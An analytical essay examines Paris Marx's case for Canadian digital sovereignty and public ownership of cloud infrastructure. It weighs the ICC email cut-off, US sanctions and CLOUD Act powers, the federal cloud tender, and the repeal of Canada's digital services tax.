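# Paris Marx on digital sovereignty and Canadian technology policy

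## Paris Marx and the argument from the International Criminal Court's lost email account

Paris Marx is a Canadian technology critic who lives in Newfoundland. He hosts the podcast *Tech Won't Save Us*, writes the newsletter *Disconnect*, and wrote the books *Road to Nowhere*, on Silicon Valley's plans for transport, and *Hyperscale* (2026), on the very large data centres behind the AI boom. He writes from the political left, often for the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives, a progressive think tank. Since late 2024 he has argued that Canada and other countries should stop depending on US technology companies. He wants publicly owned services to replace them, and is openly hostile to swapping American giants for Canadian ones.

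The usual name for the goal is digital sovereignty: the ability of a country or community to decide how to build, run and govern the digital technology it relies on. People disagree about how much independence that takes. Much of the dispute concerns the cloud, meaning computing and storage that a customer rents over a network from someone else's data centres. US companies serve about 60 per cent of Canada's cloud market, and Microsoft and Google hold 93 per cent of the market for office software, according to Tworek and Wanless, in *How to Confront Canada's Digital Dependence*. The federal government alone spent nearly $300 million with Microsoft in 2021–22. Marx would like a new public agency or a Crown corporation to take over much of this work. (A Crown corporation is a company that a Canadian government owns but that operates at some distance from ministers, such as Canada Post.)

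Governments often settle for data residency, which means keeping data on servers inside the country. This does not change which country's laws bind the company that runs the servers. Under the CLOUD Act, a 2018 US statute, US authorities can require a provider subject to US jurisdiction to hand over data wherever the provider stores it, so a US court order can still reach a file on a Microsoft server in Toronto.

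### What happened to Karim Khan's account

Marx (2026) opens his main essay on digital sovereignty with the case of the International Criminal Court's lost email account in The Hague. He wrote it in 2025 for the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives and later republished it in his newsletter. The Tyee, a Canadian news site, republished it in April 2026 under the sharper title *Every Data Centre Is a US Military Base* (2026).

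President Trump signed an executive order imposing sanctions on Karim Khan, the British chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC). *Life under sanctions* (2026) dates the order to 6 February 2025. The court had issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. Khan lost access to his UK bank accounts and Microsoft email address, and moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss provider.

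Who switched the account off is disputed. Molly Quell of the Associated Press broke the story on 15 May 2025, in a report that the mailing list Nexa (2025) copied. Court staff said that Microsoft had cancelled the address, and the company did not respond to a request for comment. Microsoft later gave more than one version of events. According to Digital Watch's *Microsoft allegedly blocked the email of the Chief Prosecutor of the International*, the company told one outlet that the court itself had moved Khan's email to Proton. In June, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told reporters that the company had neither ended nor suspended its services to the court, as heise online reported in *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court*. Because that denial refers to services to the court, Microsoft could still have cut off Khan's individual account. Techzine's *Microsoft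 denies having suspended any services to ICC* reports that the company stayed in touch with the court while "disconnecting" his account. Satariano and Smialek (2025) reported in the *New York Times* that Microsoft did suspend the account. The company told them that it had made the decision in consultation with the court and had since changed its policies.

The argument came back in February 2026, when Hugh Milward, a Microsoft vice-president, gave evidence to the British House of Commons. He said the ICC had chosen to respond to the sanction by ending the service, according to the transcript, the Business and Trade Committee's *UK trade deal with the US, India and EU* (2026). Martin Wrigley, an MP, did not believe him, since Khan had no reason of his own to stop using the account. Microsoft then asked Parliament to correct the record. It apologised for an "inaccuracy" in the claim that the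 court, "not Microsoft", had turned off the email, according to a summary from The Register in Ground News' *Microsoft Throws Spox Under the Bus in ICC Email Flap*. A second summary, Briefly's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence*, says the company still maintains that the court makes the decisions about user access.

Microsoft most likely disconnected Khan to comply with the sanctions, after talking to the court, and continued to serve everyone else there. Marx's wording is consistent with this, since he writes that Khan "lost access" and quotes a Microsoft spokesperson admitting to a "disconnection". The claim that Microsoft cut off the court itself in 2025 is wrong.

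### Cutting off service and compelling disclosure

Marx pairs the Khan case with a hearing in Paris. In June 2025 Anton Carniaux, director of public and legal affairs at Microsoft France, told the French Senate under oath that the company "cannot guarantee" that it could refuse US demands for data held in the European Union. He added that no such transfer had yet happened. *Canada's uncertain digital future*, in the legal magazine *National*, links the testimony to the French government's later decision to drop Zoom, Microsoft Teams and other US videoconferencing tools by 2027.

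Marx concludes from the two events that Washington "can request whatever data it wants or can even shut off our access". These two powers rest on different laws, and a customer needs different defences against each.

The power to cut off service comes from sanctions law. A president declares a national emergency over a foreign threat and issues an order under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. The order freezes the target's property held by Americans and forbids US persons, including companies, to provide the target with services. The statute exempts personal communications that transfer nothing of value, but a paid institutional email account probably falls outside that exemption. No judge has to approve the order beforehand, though a target can sue afterward. Three ICC judges have done so, seeking to overturn both their own sanctions and the underlying order, as MLex reported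 in *International Criminal Court sanctioned by US as judges fight blacklisting*.

To obtain data under the CLOUD Act, investigators need a warrant, subpoena or court order, and the provider can contest it. The act's own ground for a challenge protects foreign customers only if their government has signed an agreement with the United States. Canada began negotiating one in 2022. Without an agreement, the provider has to ask the court to weigh the conflict with foreign law. The phrase "whatever data it wants" therefore overstates what the act allows. But the order goes to the provider, so the customer whose data is sought may never get the chance to contest it.

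Milward offered the British MPs several reassurances, but none fully protects a customer against both disclosure orders and a forced withdrawal of service. A customer that encrypts its files and keeps the keys can make a disclosure order nearly useless, but its email will still stop if Microsoft has to withdraw the service. Azure Local helps with a cut-off because it can run some workloads disconnected from Microsoft for a period. Microsoft also promises to fight for its government customers in US courts, which is worth having, but it must obey if it loses. Data centres on British soil, which Milward pointed out are "not on wheels", do not solve either problem by themselves.

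A supplier can also cut off a customer without the US government's involvement. In September 2025, Smith told Microsoft employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (2025) that the company had disabled a set of services to a unit in Israel's defence ministry. Microsoft made the decision itself while reviewing allegations in *The Guardian*. Jim Hinton, a Canadian intellectual property lawyer, told *National* that Microsoft's terms of service have for years allowed it to shut off access at any time. A Canadian private supplier could put the same clause in its contracts.

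### From one prosecutor to a whole institution

For most of 2025 and 2026, it was easy to reply to Marx that Khan was one man, and that suspending one person's email account is much less drastic than cutting off a government. Milward gave an economic reason to doubt that the United States would ever go that far. Technology is among its greatest exports, so it would damage itself by cutting off an ally. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, answered, "They were threatening to invade Greenland."

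On 9 October 2026 the United States put the court itself on its sanctions list. Secretary of State Marco Rubio described the aim as "crippling its ability to operate", according to Xinhua's *U.S. sanctions International Criminal Court* (2026). The order already covered Khan and 16 other people, and it now froze all of the court's American-held property, as the compliance blog Mr. Sanctions explained in *October 9, 2026* (2026). Sanctions on the whole court test Marx's analogy far better than the loss of one email account, and the results were mixed.

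The Treasury issued four licences along with the designation. One, listed by Mr. Sanctions as General License 14, covers telecommunications and enterprise software. It lets US firms keep supplying, developing and maintaining the court's business software and has no end date, according to a Dutch newspaper report that the Russian state agency Sputnik relayed in *媒体：国际刑事法院尽管遭受制裁仍能继续与美国IT公司合作* (2026). A State Department spokesperson said that sanctions often include exemptions that serve US economic and security interests, which is close to Milward's point. The United States therefore chose not to cut off the court's software, although it had the legal means to do so and wanted to hurt the court.

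But the court's office software now depends on a permission that the US Treasury can withdraw. A separate licence, which covers the activities the court needs to keep operating, lasts only 180 days, until early April 2027. The State Department said this period was meant to give the court's member countries time to show progress on US concerns. This is the kind of leverage Marx describes, and the US can exert it without cutting off any service.

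A licence also only permits a company to keep working with the court and cannot require it to. Vedomosti's *Microsoft отказался от сотрудничества с МУС из-за ограничений США* (2026) reported in September, before the designation, that Microsoft had stopped working with the court, and Demokraatti's *Tutkijat* (2026) said in November that the new sanctions block Microsoft's services there. Both reports conflict with the licence, which is better evidence of what the law allows. It is unclear what Microsoft has done since October.

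A Dutch company's withdrawal is more awkward for Marx. ProcoliX, which supplied the court with cloud services and secure email, gave up its contracts in September, according to CNews' *Америка бьет по Европе* (2026), whose headline attributes such departures to fear of US sanctions. Khan had moved to a Swiss provider, but it seems the court could not rely on ProcoliX. Leaving American suppliers may not be enough if the replacement has American customers or needs American banks.

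The court's experience shows that the power exists and that an American government will use it on an institution it detests, but it is almost no guide to how likely a cut-off of Canada is. Sanctions on Canada's government would need a new order and a new emergency, and Canada, unlike the court, buys an enormous amount from the United States and could retaliate. In *US sanctions*, Anderson (2026) interviewed the scholar Benjamin Thorne, who suggested that the administration may regard the court as an "institutional pilot", a trial run for use against others. That is speculation, though not absurd. The argument for preparing therefore has to rest on how bad a cut-off would be.

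### Four premises and two conclusions

The email account is only the opening of Marx's essay. The argument as a whole has four premises:

1. The US government can cut off services that American companies provide, and can obtain the data they hold.
2. Dependence on those companies gives Washington leverage over other countries' laws.
3. The profits from digital services leave Canada for the United States.
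4. The pursuit of profit is itself the source of many of the harms that digital technology does.

Marx cites CUSMA, the trade agreement between Canada, the United States and Mexico, as an example of American leverage over Canada. The agreement limits Canada's ability to regulate data flows, demand source code or require companies to keep Canadians' data in the country. He also cites American pressure on Canadian legislation, including the digital services tax that Canada dropped in June 2025.

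The claim about profits is the easiest to check against numbers. The Canadian Shield Institute calculated in *Europe Wants Digital Sovereignty; Trade Data Reveals Deepening Digital Dependence* (2026) that US services delivered digitally to Canada are worth more than steel, aluminum and lumber combined. The same article puts American sales of such services to the European Union at US$251 billion in 2025, up from US$113 billion in 2015. Pharmaceuticals, the largest category of goods Europe sells to the US, come to US$192 billion. These flows are large, but the measure is generous, because "digitally deliverable" covers any service that could be delivered over a network, including a consultant's advice given in person.

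Canada also exports digital services, which brought in US$84 billion from all countries in 2024, according to the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada. Since 2005, these exports have grown nearly four times faster than Canada's goods exports. Global Affairs Canada's *State of Trade 2026* (2026) calls service exports, especially digitally enabled ones, more diversified and resilient than merchandise exports. The Centre for Future Work puts the American surplus in services of every kind at 37 per cent of what Canada buys from the United States, which means that Americans spend about $63 on Canadian services for every $100 that Canadians spend on American ones. The actual surplus may be smaller, because official statistics probably miss some of Canada's digital exports, according to a think-tank paper that The Logic reported on.

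Marx is right about the direction in which the money flows, but these figures don't establish that "the bulk of the economic gains" goes to the United States. A payment for a service is not the same as profit, and the buyer gets something in return. To support his claim, Marx would need figures for the profits Google and Microsoft make in Canada, which none of these sources isolate.

The first three premises, if true, are reasons to stop buying from American companies, but they support buying from a privately owned Canadian cloud company about as well as from a Crown corporation. The private company would have no American parent for Washington to give orders to, and its profits would stay in Canada. ProcoliX complicates this a little, since a public supplier with a legal duty to serve could not withdraw so easily. Marx needs the claim about the profit motive to argue for public ownership,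 and Khan's email is irrelevant to that claim.

He knows this, which is why he attacks Canadian technology executives who have taken up the language of sovereignty. He writes that they want public contracts, subsidies and lighter regulation, and would rather "join the digital colonizers" than defeat them. As evidence of the harm done by the profit motive, he lists eroded workers' rights in the gig economy, false information on social media and the collapse of journalism's funding. These complaints are serious, but a defender of private ownership can blame all of them on weak regulation, and the essay does little to rule that out. In an interview with Konrad Bleyer-Simon for the *Green European Journal*, he compares public technology to public broadcasters, postal services and banks, which governments set up where markets fell short. He also grants that the big companies opened the internet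 to people without technical skill, which he calls "a positive thing". This complicates his case that the same companies' search for profit caused the harms.

Part of Marx's argument is historical. In the late 1980s, Marx recounts, Senator Al Gore told the Senate that the nation that best absorbed high-performance computing into its economy would probably become the dominant "intellectual, economic, and technological force" of the next century. The internet had begun as a military and academic project. In 1995, with Gore as vice-president, the Clinton administration finished handing the internet's public infrastructure to private companies, and proposals to reserve a "public lane" on the "information superhighway" failed. American firms got a head start and easier access to capital, while their government pressed other countries to deregulate telecommunications and remove trade barriers.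 Marx concludes that private control was a political choice and that another government could choose differently. That seems right, though it leaves open whether a public internet would have turned out better.

Canadians who worry about dependence on US technology disagree about whether to abandon it. Michael Karanicolas, a law professor at Dalhousie University, told *National* that abandoning it is not feasible, and recommended diversifying, with more open-source software and technology owned by nonprofits. Hinton considers this view defeatist and blames a lack of political will, though he too would "build the new house before we move out of the old house".

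### Auckland and Berlin

Marx took the argument abroad in 2025 in a talk in Auckland, which he released as the podcast episode *Digital Sovereignty in a Time of Rising Fascism*. He presented Silicon Valley's alliance with Trump as a reason to rethink the politics of the internet and to challenge the world's shared dependence on companies that had embraced "the project of American empire".

In Berlin, Marx gave a talk titled "Reject US Tech. Embrace Digital Sovereignty" at re:publica, a conference on digital society. Governments had spent years trying to restrain American companies without angering them or Washington too much, and he told Europeans to abandon that cautious approach. According to the conference's summary, re:publica's *#rp25 speaker Paris Marx*, he called for stricter rules and a real alternative to US technology, with like-minded countries developing the services and physical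 infrastructure together. He also wanted them to drop the model in which engineers build what serves shareholder value.

In his interview with Bleyer-Simon, Marx is more specific about where he thinks Europe has gone wrong. He says the EU's data protection law focuses on individual rights when it should reduce data collection, and that its competition rules let people choose a browser or an app store but leave the tech giants dominant. He also argues that paying for European alternatives will not be enough unless the EU also reins in the dominant companies, because the new services will struggle to compete with them.

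## The federal cloud contract and the proposal for a publicly owned cloud

In 2024 the Canadian government began choosing companies to supply its departments with cloud services for an estimated 25 years. By early 2025 Shared Services Canada, the department that runs most federal information technology, had narrowed the candidates to Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. Mark Carney promised during that spring's election campaign to review the process. Shortly before the vote, Marx described this in Disconnect as a pledge to put Canadian providers first.

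Carney won, and the competition went ahead with the same four companies, whether or not his review took place. According to Shared Services Canada's tender notice, *Final Challenge-Based Solicitation (CBS)*, the companies received draft terms in August 2025 and the final version on 26 November, with bids due on 23 January 2026. The department had published no award by July 2026.

The government opened a second competition for Canadian suppliers. In its request for information, Shared Services Canada (2025) asked for providers that would keep federal data exclusively in Canada. Neither the providers nor their ultimate parent companies could be subject to foreign laws that let another government interrupt the service or obtain the data without Canada's written consent. These conditions address both dangers that Marx draws from the Khan case. Trade law probably explains why the government added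 a competition instead of changing the main tender. The main tender falls under the World Trade Organization's procurement agreement and eleven other trade deals, which make it hard to exclude foreign bidders. For the Canadian competition, the department invoked a national security exception to all of those agreements.

But a later notice from Shared Services Canada, *REQUEST FOR INFORMATION*, describes the new contracts as "complementary to—rather than replacements for" the others. Departments will be able to buy from a Canadian company, but nothing so far obliges them to leave an American one. An opinion article in The Hill Times, *Budget suggests Carney blinked again in pursuit of digital sovereignty*, criticized the government for not funding the "Canadian sovereign cloud" it had pledged in September 2025.

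The federal government's dependence on U.S. cloud companies has deepened. Federal bodies spent almost $1.3 billion on cloud services from Amazon, Microsoft and Google between 2021 and September 2025, more than $1 billion of it with Microsoft, according to rdnewsnow's *National Defence using U.S. cloud services for ‘mission critical’ applications* (2025). The air force uses software on Amazon's servers to coordinate and maintain aircraft, and the military pay platform relies on Microsoft's servers. In *National Defence Has Doubled New Contracts With U.S. Tech Giants*, Cosh (2026) counted $67.7 million in new defence contracts with the same three companies and their Canadian subsidiaries.

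### What Marx would build

Marx uses "public cloud" to mean infrastructure that a public body owns and runs, whereas the industry uses the term for a commercial service open to any paying customer. In an article for the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives after the election, he proposed that a publicly financed Crown corporation build and run data centres for the federal government. It might later take other customers. Marx points out that the government already owns data centres and did more of its computing in-house before it turned to private suppliers.

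Next, Marx wants a properly funded public agency or Crown corporation to adapt existing open-source software so that governments can replace Microsoft 365 and schools can replace Google Classroom. Its staff would work closely with the institutions that use the tools, and some development could happen locally, on a model like that of public libraries. In time, the same infrastructure could host platforms for the general public that would not need to collect data for advertisers or push extreme content to keep people watching.

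His reasons go beyond the danger from Washington. A commercial cloud provider earns more when its customers use more computing, and Marx says smaller firms have long complained of steep price rises and pressure to buy services they did not need. He thinks the providers now promote generative AI partly to keep their cloud businesses growing. That growth requires more hyperscale data centres, which have tens of thousands of servers and use a great deal of energy and water. A government with its own infrastructure could build only what it needed and check whether an AI tool helped public servants before adopting it.

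I'm not sure public ownership would bring this restraint by itself.

 

The federal government is pressing its departments to adopt AI. Pringle (2026) reported in *Feds to spend $1 billion on digital transformation of public service* that it will spend $1 billion on the effort while cutting the public service by 10 per cent by 2029. A Crown corporation would have to supply the computing those departments order. If it had to cover its own costs, as Canada Post must, it would have much the same reason as Amazon to sell more computing. The public financing Marx proposes would avoid that incentive for as long as the funding continued.

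### The international plan

The Canadian proposal is a national version of a larger plan that Marx had helped to write a few months earlier as one of five lead authors. In December 2024, *Reclaiming Digital Sovereignty* (Rikap, Durand and colleagues, 2024) proposed a publicly led "digital stack", meaning the layers that deliver a digital service, from cables, chips and data centres to software and platforms. The plan has no budget. The group that wrote it came together over a letter opposing big technology companies' attempts to impose their products on Brazil's public sector. Without funding, the group gathered contributions from more than 40 people and organisations in under two months.

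Non-profit international consortia would run the data centres, ideally with help from a new United Nations agency modelled on those for post and telecommunications. Regional groups of countries could start sooner. Universal platforms, such as search engines and large AI models, would run on top of this infrastructure. New public institutions with seats for both states and civil society would govern these platforms as commons. Companies could sell their own services through a public marketplace that did not lock customers in. To guarantee demand, governments would buy from that marketplace and end their contracts with the big companies as soon as the law allowed.

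An international public research agency, independent of private money, would try to win skilled people back from technology companies and would choose its problems by social need. Governments would adopt AI only where they had evidence of benefit and no practical alternative. The authors also want a Digital Non-Aligned Movement, through which countries that don't want to rely on American or Chinese companies could share what they cannot build separately. Sharing would also reduce the number of data centres the world needs. In the meantime, taxes and regulation would weaken the dominant technology companies.

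According to the paper, most countries cannot achieve digital sovereignty alone because the investment is too great. This is in some tension with a call for Canada to begin. The authors do allow for such a start, since they treat sovereignty as a matter of degree and say that individual countries can take the first steps towards a public stack. But they also insist that their proposals are "not a menu from which to choose a few items".

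Hosting federal email and tax records is a limited task that Canada, a rich country that already runs data centres, could take on alone. Building a competitive search engine is a much larger one and would require the partner countries Marx called for in Berlin. The conflict over control is harder to resolve, because the 2024 paper calls for institutions "with autonomy from specific governments", partly to prevent surveillance, while a Crown corporation belongs to one government. Marx's Canadian articles do not explain what would stop that government from misusing the data.

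### Who owns the servers, and whose law applies

Marx's case for a Crown corporation is easiest to judge against the two alternatives Ottawa is actually buying.

| | US provider with Canadian data centres | Canadian private provider | Crown corporation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure to US data demands | High, wherever the data sits | Low without US business, higher with it | Low if it has no US operations |
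| Risk of cut-off | US sanctions or the company's own decision | No US parent, but it could withdraw, fail or be sold | A law could oblige it to serve, though ministers could starve it of money |
| Where profits go | Mostly to the US parent | To its owners, after payments to foreign suppliers | To the public purse, which also bears any losses |
| Who sets priorities | Executives and shareholders of the US parent | The company's managers and investors | Its board and the government |
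| Dependence on US chips | High | High | High |

A publicly owned cloud would still depend on foreign chips, the last row of the table. Solon Angel, who runs the Ottawa startup Remitian, said in *The Conservatives and Liberals offer totally different visions for AI* (Hemmadi, 2025) that real sovereignty in computing would require control over the chips: "We do not have that." Ottawa gave the Toronto AI company Cohere $240 million, which Cohere will use to buy capacity from CoreWeave, an American firm, in a Canadian data centre full of Nvidia chips. Dependence on chips is less immediate than dependence on cloud services, however, because servers already installed in Canada would keep running if Washington stopped the sale of new ones.

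The difference between Canadian ownership and freedom from US law came up again in November 2026, when the government expanded its AI Compute Access Fund, which subsidises companies' computing costs. The fund now defines a sovereign compute provider as one that is incorporated in Canada, has "ultimate Canadian ownership and decision-making authority", runs its computing infrastructure in Canada, and processes and stores data there. Companies that use such a provider can recover up to 80 per cent of eligible costs, while those that use a foreign company's Canadian subsidiary can recover at most 50 per cent.

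Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, thinks the definition is strong on reducing dependence on foreign suppliers but weak on protecting data. In *The Three Branches of Digital Sovereignty*, Geist (2026) explains that a US court applying the CLOUD Act asks whether a company has sufficient links to the United States and possession, custody or control of the records, rather than who owns the company. A Canadian-owned company with American operations can meet both conditions. He adds that the fund does not define Canadian decision-making authority.

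Geist is right, and the government had already written a better test. Its 2025 request for cloud suppliers asked whether foreign law could reach the provider, which is what matters. Taken literally, though, that test would exclude many successful Canadian companies, because such companies usually sell to Americans. A Crown corporation that served only Canadian institutions would pass easily. According to Geist, the Treasury Board, which sets rules for federal departments, accepts that the government has full legal control only when it runs a service itself or the provider operates entirely under Canadian jurisdiction. This is the best support in official policy for Marx's proposal, although it would also allow a purely domestic private company.

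### Could the government do it?

Part of the first stage already exists. Shared Services Canada runs its own data centres and, in a briefing for its minister, *Question Period Note* (2026), ranks fully government-owned ones as "maximum sovereignty". It also plans a sovereign private cloud that would start with computing, storage and networking and add services later, according to its *Standing Committee on Government Operations and Estimates (OGGO)* (2026). But the same briefing shows the department's planned spending falling from $2.36 billion in 2026–27 to $2.1 billion two years later, with about 450 fewer staff.

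Shared Services Canada has a middling record. In 2024–25, 65 per cent of its projects finished on time, on scope and on budget, against a target of 70 per cent. It resolved 55 per cent of critical incidents within its service standards, against a target of only 60 per cent. An earlier internal evaluation found that departments could buy commercial cloud services through its portal in two days on average, but the average rose to 278 days when the evaluation included requests that had to go through Shared Services Canada's own processes. Federal use of the cloud through these arrangements still grew from $1.4 million in 2019–20 to $156.9 million in 2022–23, which suggests strong demand from departments.

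The government's worst failure, the Phoenix pay system, only partly supports the case against Marx's proposal. Phoenix underpaid, overpaid or failed to pay large numbers of public servants after its launch in 2016, and the auditor general called it an "incomprehensible failure of project management and oversight". It shows that Ottawa manages big projects badly, which would hurt a Crown corporation, but it also failed despite being built by a private contractor, IBM. Its replacement will come from another company, Minnesota-based Dayforce, which has a $173-million contract for 15 months of building and testing, The Logic reported.

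Reform from inside government has not been easy either. Sean Boots, who worked at the Canadian Digital Service, a federal team set up to improve online services, writes of the team's early hopes, "It didn't work out that way" (Boots, 2026, *I hoped the system would have had more capacity for institutional reform*). In September 2026 Carney announced that the team would join Shared Services Canada in a new body, Digital Transformation Canada. It will run and buy federal technology under Patrick Pichette, a former Google executive and a venture capitalist who led his firm's investment in Cohere (Hemmadi, 2026, *Ottawa taps Patrick Pichette to lead new digital transformation agency*). The new body has the reach that Marx's public agency would need, but Pichette comes from the industry whose influence Marx distrusts.

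Europe offers better evidence for the software stage. The German state of Schleswig-Holstein is replacing Microsoft Office with LibreOffice, and Microsoft's email programs with Open-Xchange and Thunderbird. It finished moving more than 40,000 mailboxes in October 2025. That December, its digital ministry said almost 80 per cent of workplaces outside the tax administration had switched office software. Some specialist applications still need Microsoft's programs. The ministry expected to save more than €15 million in licence fees in 2026 and to spend a one-off €9 million that year. These are the state's own figures, and the licence savings don't include staff time lost to retraining and outages.

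Schleswig-Holstein also had help from Dataport, a public IT company that several north German states own together. Canada has no equivalent, and Dataport is close to what Marx has in mind. Such a switch can still be reversed. Munich finished moving about 15,000 computers to Linux in 2013, but its council voted four years later to go back to Windows. The German savings are encouraging, but Canada can't assume that its own would grow in proportion to its federal public service, which is roughly ten times the size of Schleswig-Holstein's administration.

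### The case for private suppliers

Large American providers offer far more than storage. Microsoft has approval to sell the Canadian government about 750 types of service, while ThinkOn, an Ontario cloud company, has approval for 49, according to a LinkedIn post cited in The DropTimes' *Canada’s Federal Cloud Procurement Draws Sovereignty and Lock-In Scrutiny*. The large providers can also spread the cost of security teams and new features over customers around the world. Amazon's cloud business took in US$33 billion in one quarter of 2025, while Ottawa had awarded it just over $220 million in contracts since 2020, according to The Logic. A Crown corporation could not match that scale, and Marx does not estimate what it would charge.

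The reply is that a government does not need every service on the list, and that using such a wide range makes leaving difficult. Several federal bodies, including the Competition Bureau, use proprietary Amazon services, so they would have to rebuild software to move it elsewhere. A low price at the start of a 25-year relationship is worth less if the customer cannot credibly threaten to leave. A large provider's scale helps with security against criminals, but not against a lawful order from the US government. Public provision is therefore best suited to ordinary office systems and storage, and least suited to unusual or fast-changing services.

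Canadian companies say they can offer the government cloud services without an American parent company, and without waiting for a new state enterprise. BetaKit's *Canadian cloud providers unite to launch sovereign cloud offering for government* describes how ThinkOn, Hypertec, Aptum and eStruxture have combined their data centres, hardware and software into one offer. They start from a weak position, since ThinkOn was the only Canadian firm among the eight with federal agreements for sensitive cloud services, according to The Logic. Yet ThinkOn (2026) says it already runs the infrastructure behind CANChat, an AI assistant built by federal public servants, for thousands of employees in 23 departments.

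Marx's objection to these firms' allies is partly political. In 2024 Canadian technology executives fought a plan to tax a larger share of capital gains above $250,000, and some openly backed the Conservatives. Carney dropped the plan soon after taking office. In April 2025 the Council of Canadian Innovators, an industry lobby group, published a letter from more than 150 chief executives asking Ottawa to buy Canadian. In Marx's view, the same people were presenting old demands as "economic sovereignty". The council's president, Benjamin Bergen, told Hemmadi that buying Canadian AI would stimulate the economy by making government more efficient and giving domestic developers revenue.

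Present evidence suggests that some of the companies can do the work, whatever their executives' motives. Marx's better argument is that a subsidy to a private provider leaves the assets, the future profits and the power to raise prices with its owners, who may later sell to an American buyer. Contracts could guard against some of this by limiting foreign takeovers and giving the government a right to take over the service. If Ottawa will not write such terms, the case for public ownership of the infrastructure becomes much stronger.

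Public ownership now has a few advocates in Parliament. In October, Legree (2026) reported in *Senators, experts push for public ownership of digital industries, AI data centres* that Senator Andrew Cardozo is leading a campaign for Canada Post, or another Crown corporation, to take charge of the country's digital sovereignty. There is some logic to choosing Canada Post, which already carries Canadians' private messages, and the Canadian Shield Institute's *Can Canada Post keep Posting Through It?* (2026) argues that the post has always been sovereign infrastructure. But Canada Post lost nearly $1.6 billion in 2025, and running data centres has little in common with delivering letters. A new corporation would cost more to set up, but it would not also have to rescue the postal service.

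## The digital services tax and Canada's retreat from regulating platforms

A public cloud would take years to build. In the meantime, Marx wants governments to tax and regulate the American companies they still depend on, and he thinks Canada has given up much of its freedom to do so. His main evidence is the digital services tax, which the government abandoned the day before the first payments were due.

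### The tax and its repeal

The tax was 3 per cent of a large digital company's revenue from Canadian users, after the first $20 million. It applied to companies with worldwide revenue of at least €750 million (Geist, 2025, *Ignoring the Warning Signs*). It covered revenue from advertising, social media, the sale of user data, and online marketplaces such as Airbnb and Uber. Because the tax fell on revenue, a company owed it even if it made no profit in Canada. The Parliamentary Budget Officer expected it to raise $7.2 billion over five years.

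The government announced the tax in 2020 to tax companies that might otherwise pay nothing on their Canadian revenue, as Department of Finance Canada's *Canada rescinds digital services tax to advance broader trade negotiations* (2025) explains. It took effect in 2024 but applied retroactively to 2022, so the first bill was large. About $2 billion was due on 30 June 2025, according to Engadget's *Canada caves to Trump and rescinds its digital service tax*.

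On the Friday before, Trump suspended trade talks over the tax, which he called "a direct and blatant attack on our country", Fortune (2025) reported. He and Carney spoke on Sunday, and the finance minister, François-Philippe Champagne, then announced that Canada would rescind the tax. The government halted Monday's collection and promised legislation to repeal the act. The two countries would resume talks and aim for a deal by 21 July.

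Marx writes in his main essay that the announcement came the night before the tax "was supposed to come into effect", but it had been in effect since the previous year. He had described the timing correctly in Disconnect just after the announcement, writing that companies were about to make their first payments. If anything, the correction strengthens his argument, because Canada gave up a law already in force and money it was about to collect.

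### What Canada got in return

Canada got the trade talks restarted but did not get a lasting deal. On 20 July 2026 Trump ordered extra tariffs of 50 per cent on certain Canadian goods, citing "discriminatory treatment of American products", according to Xinhua's *Why the latest round of Canada-U.S. trade talks collapsed?* (2026). Four weeks later the two sides seemed close to a settlement. In a post quoted in Appleton's *They Already Had Almost Everything* (2026), the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said the settlement would include "digital trade alignment". The phrase suggested formal commitments on the digital services tax and the streaming law, and Canada had already given way on both, as Geist (2026) argued in *Culture Off the Table?*.

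The talks collapsed on 21 August, and the tariffs, on about US$20 billion of goods, took effect just after midnight. Carney announced matching tariffs from 8 September. He blamed late American demands that would have limited Canada's trade with other countries and weakened its protections for culture and the French language. People familiar with the talks told Politico that late Canadian demands over heavy trucks were a key sticking point. Greer said no further talks were scheduled. Within days, Bloc Québécois leader Yves-François Blanchet called on Carney to bring back the digital services tax, Collins (2026) reported in *Culture change*.

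Before the repeal, Marx warned on Bluesky that Carney would prove that "he can be pushed around" if he gave in, according to Common Dreams (2025). The events of 2026 are consistent with that warning but don't prove it right, because Trump might have imposed the tariffs a year earlier if Canada had kept the tax, and digital policy seems to have been a minor part of the final quarrel.

Geist had warned for years that the tax would provoke retaliation, but he thought dropping it unilaterally made little sense. He would have used it as leverage, by delaying it for a month or settling it within a broader agreement. He and Marx hold similar views on how the repeal was handled.

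His objections to the tax itself are harder for Marx to answer. In 2024 Google began charging Canadian advertisers a 2.5 per cent fee in anticipation of the tax, so Canadian businesses were already paying much of Google's share. The tax was meant to reach American profits, but a good part of the revenue would have come from Canada's own economy. Canada had also refused to extend an international moratorium on new taxes of this kind while countries negotiated a global agreement at the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies. Marx replies that the United States, first under Biden and then under Trump, blocked the most important parts of that agreement. If he is right, Canada could have waited indefinitely for one.

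### How much of a veto Washington has

Marx argues that dependence on American technology gives Washington a near-veto over Canadian law, whichever party holds the White House. He points out that Biden's officials also pressed Canada over the streaming bill and the tax. The evidence supports him on this. Before Trump returned to office, the US had already begun a formal trade dispute over the tax, and its trade representative had talked of using "all available tools" against such taxes. Geist, who agrees with Marx about little else here, says that members of Congress from both parties shared this opposition.

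"Veto" is too strong a word, though, because Canada went ahead with both the streaming law and the tax despite objections from Biden's officials. Under Trump, the consequences of going ahead became more serious.

The larger difficulty for Marx is that the pressure came from Trump's threat of tariffs, which hurt Canada because its exporters depend on American customers. Tariffs would hurt just as much if every federal department ran its email on a Crown corporation's servers. The dispute over the tax is therefore good evidence that Washington will use trade to protect its technology companies, but weak evidence that buying less from them would make Canada freer to regulate them.

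The Online News Act is a better example of leverage that comes from dependence on the technology itself. The act was supposed to make large platforms pay for news, and Meta responded by blocking links to news in Canada. It could do so without threats from American officials because so many Canadians used its platforms.

Marx also blames CUSMA. He objects to its limits on rules about data flows, data storage and source code, and to its restrictions on Canada's power to treat foreign technology firms differently from domestic ones. He does not discuss the agreement's exceptions, which matter a great deal for his proposal. The agreement did not stop Ottawa from opening its separate cloud competition for Canadian suppliers, or from favouring Canadian-owned computing in its subsidies. A publicly owned cloud for government data looks feasible under the same rules. The clauses are probably a bigger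 obstacle to laws that bind private business, such as a requirement that every social media company keep its Canadian users' data in Canada.

### The fate of the other laws

Marx writes that two more measures from Justin Trudeau's time, planned rules for AI and a bill on harmful behaviour on platforms, were "put on ice". He attributes this to Canadian technology executives, who wanted less regulation, and to Carney, who wanted investment. Because these reasons are domestic, the two measures add little to the argument that the United States holds a veto.

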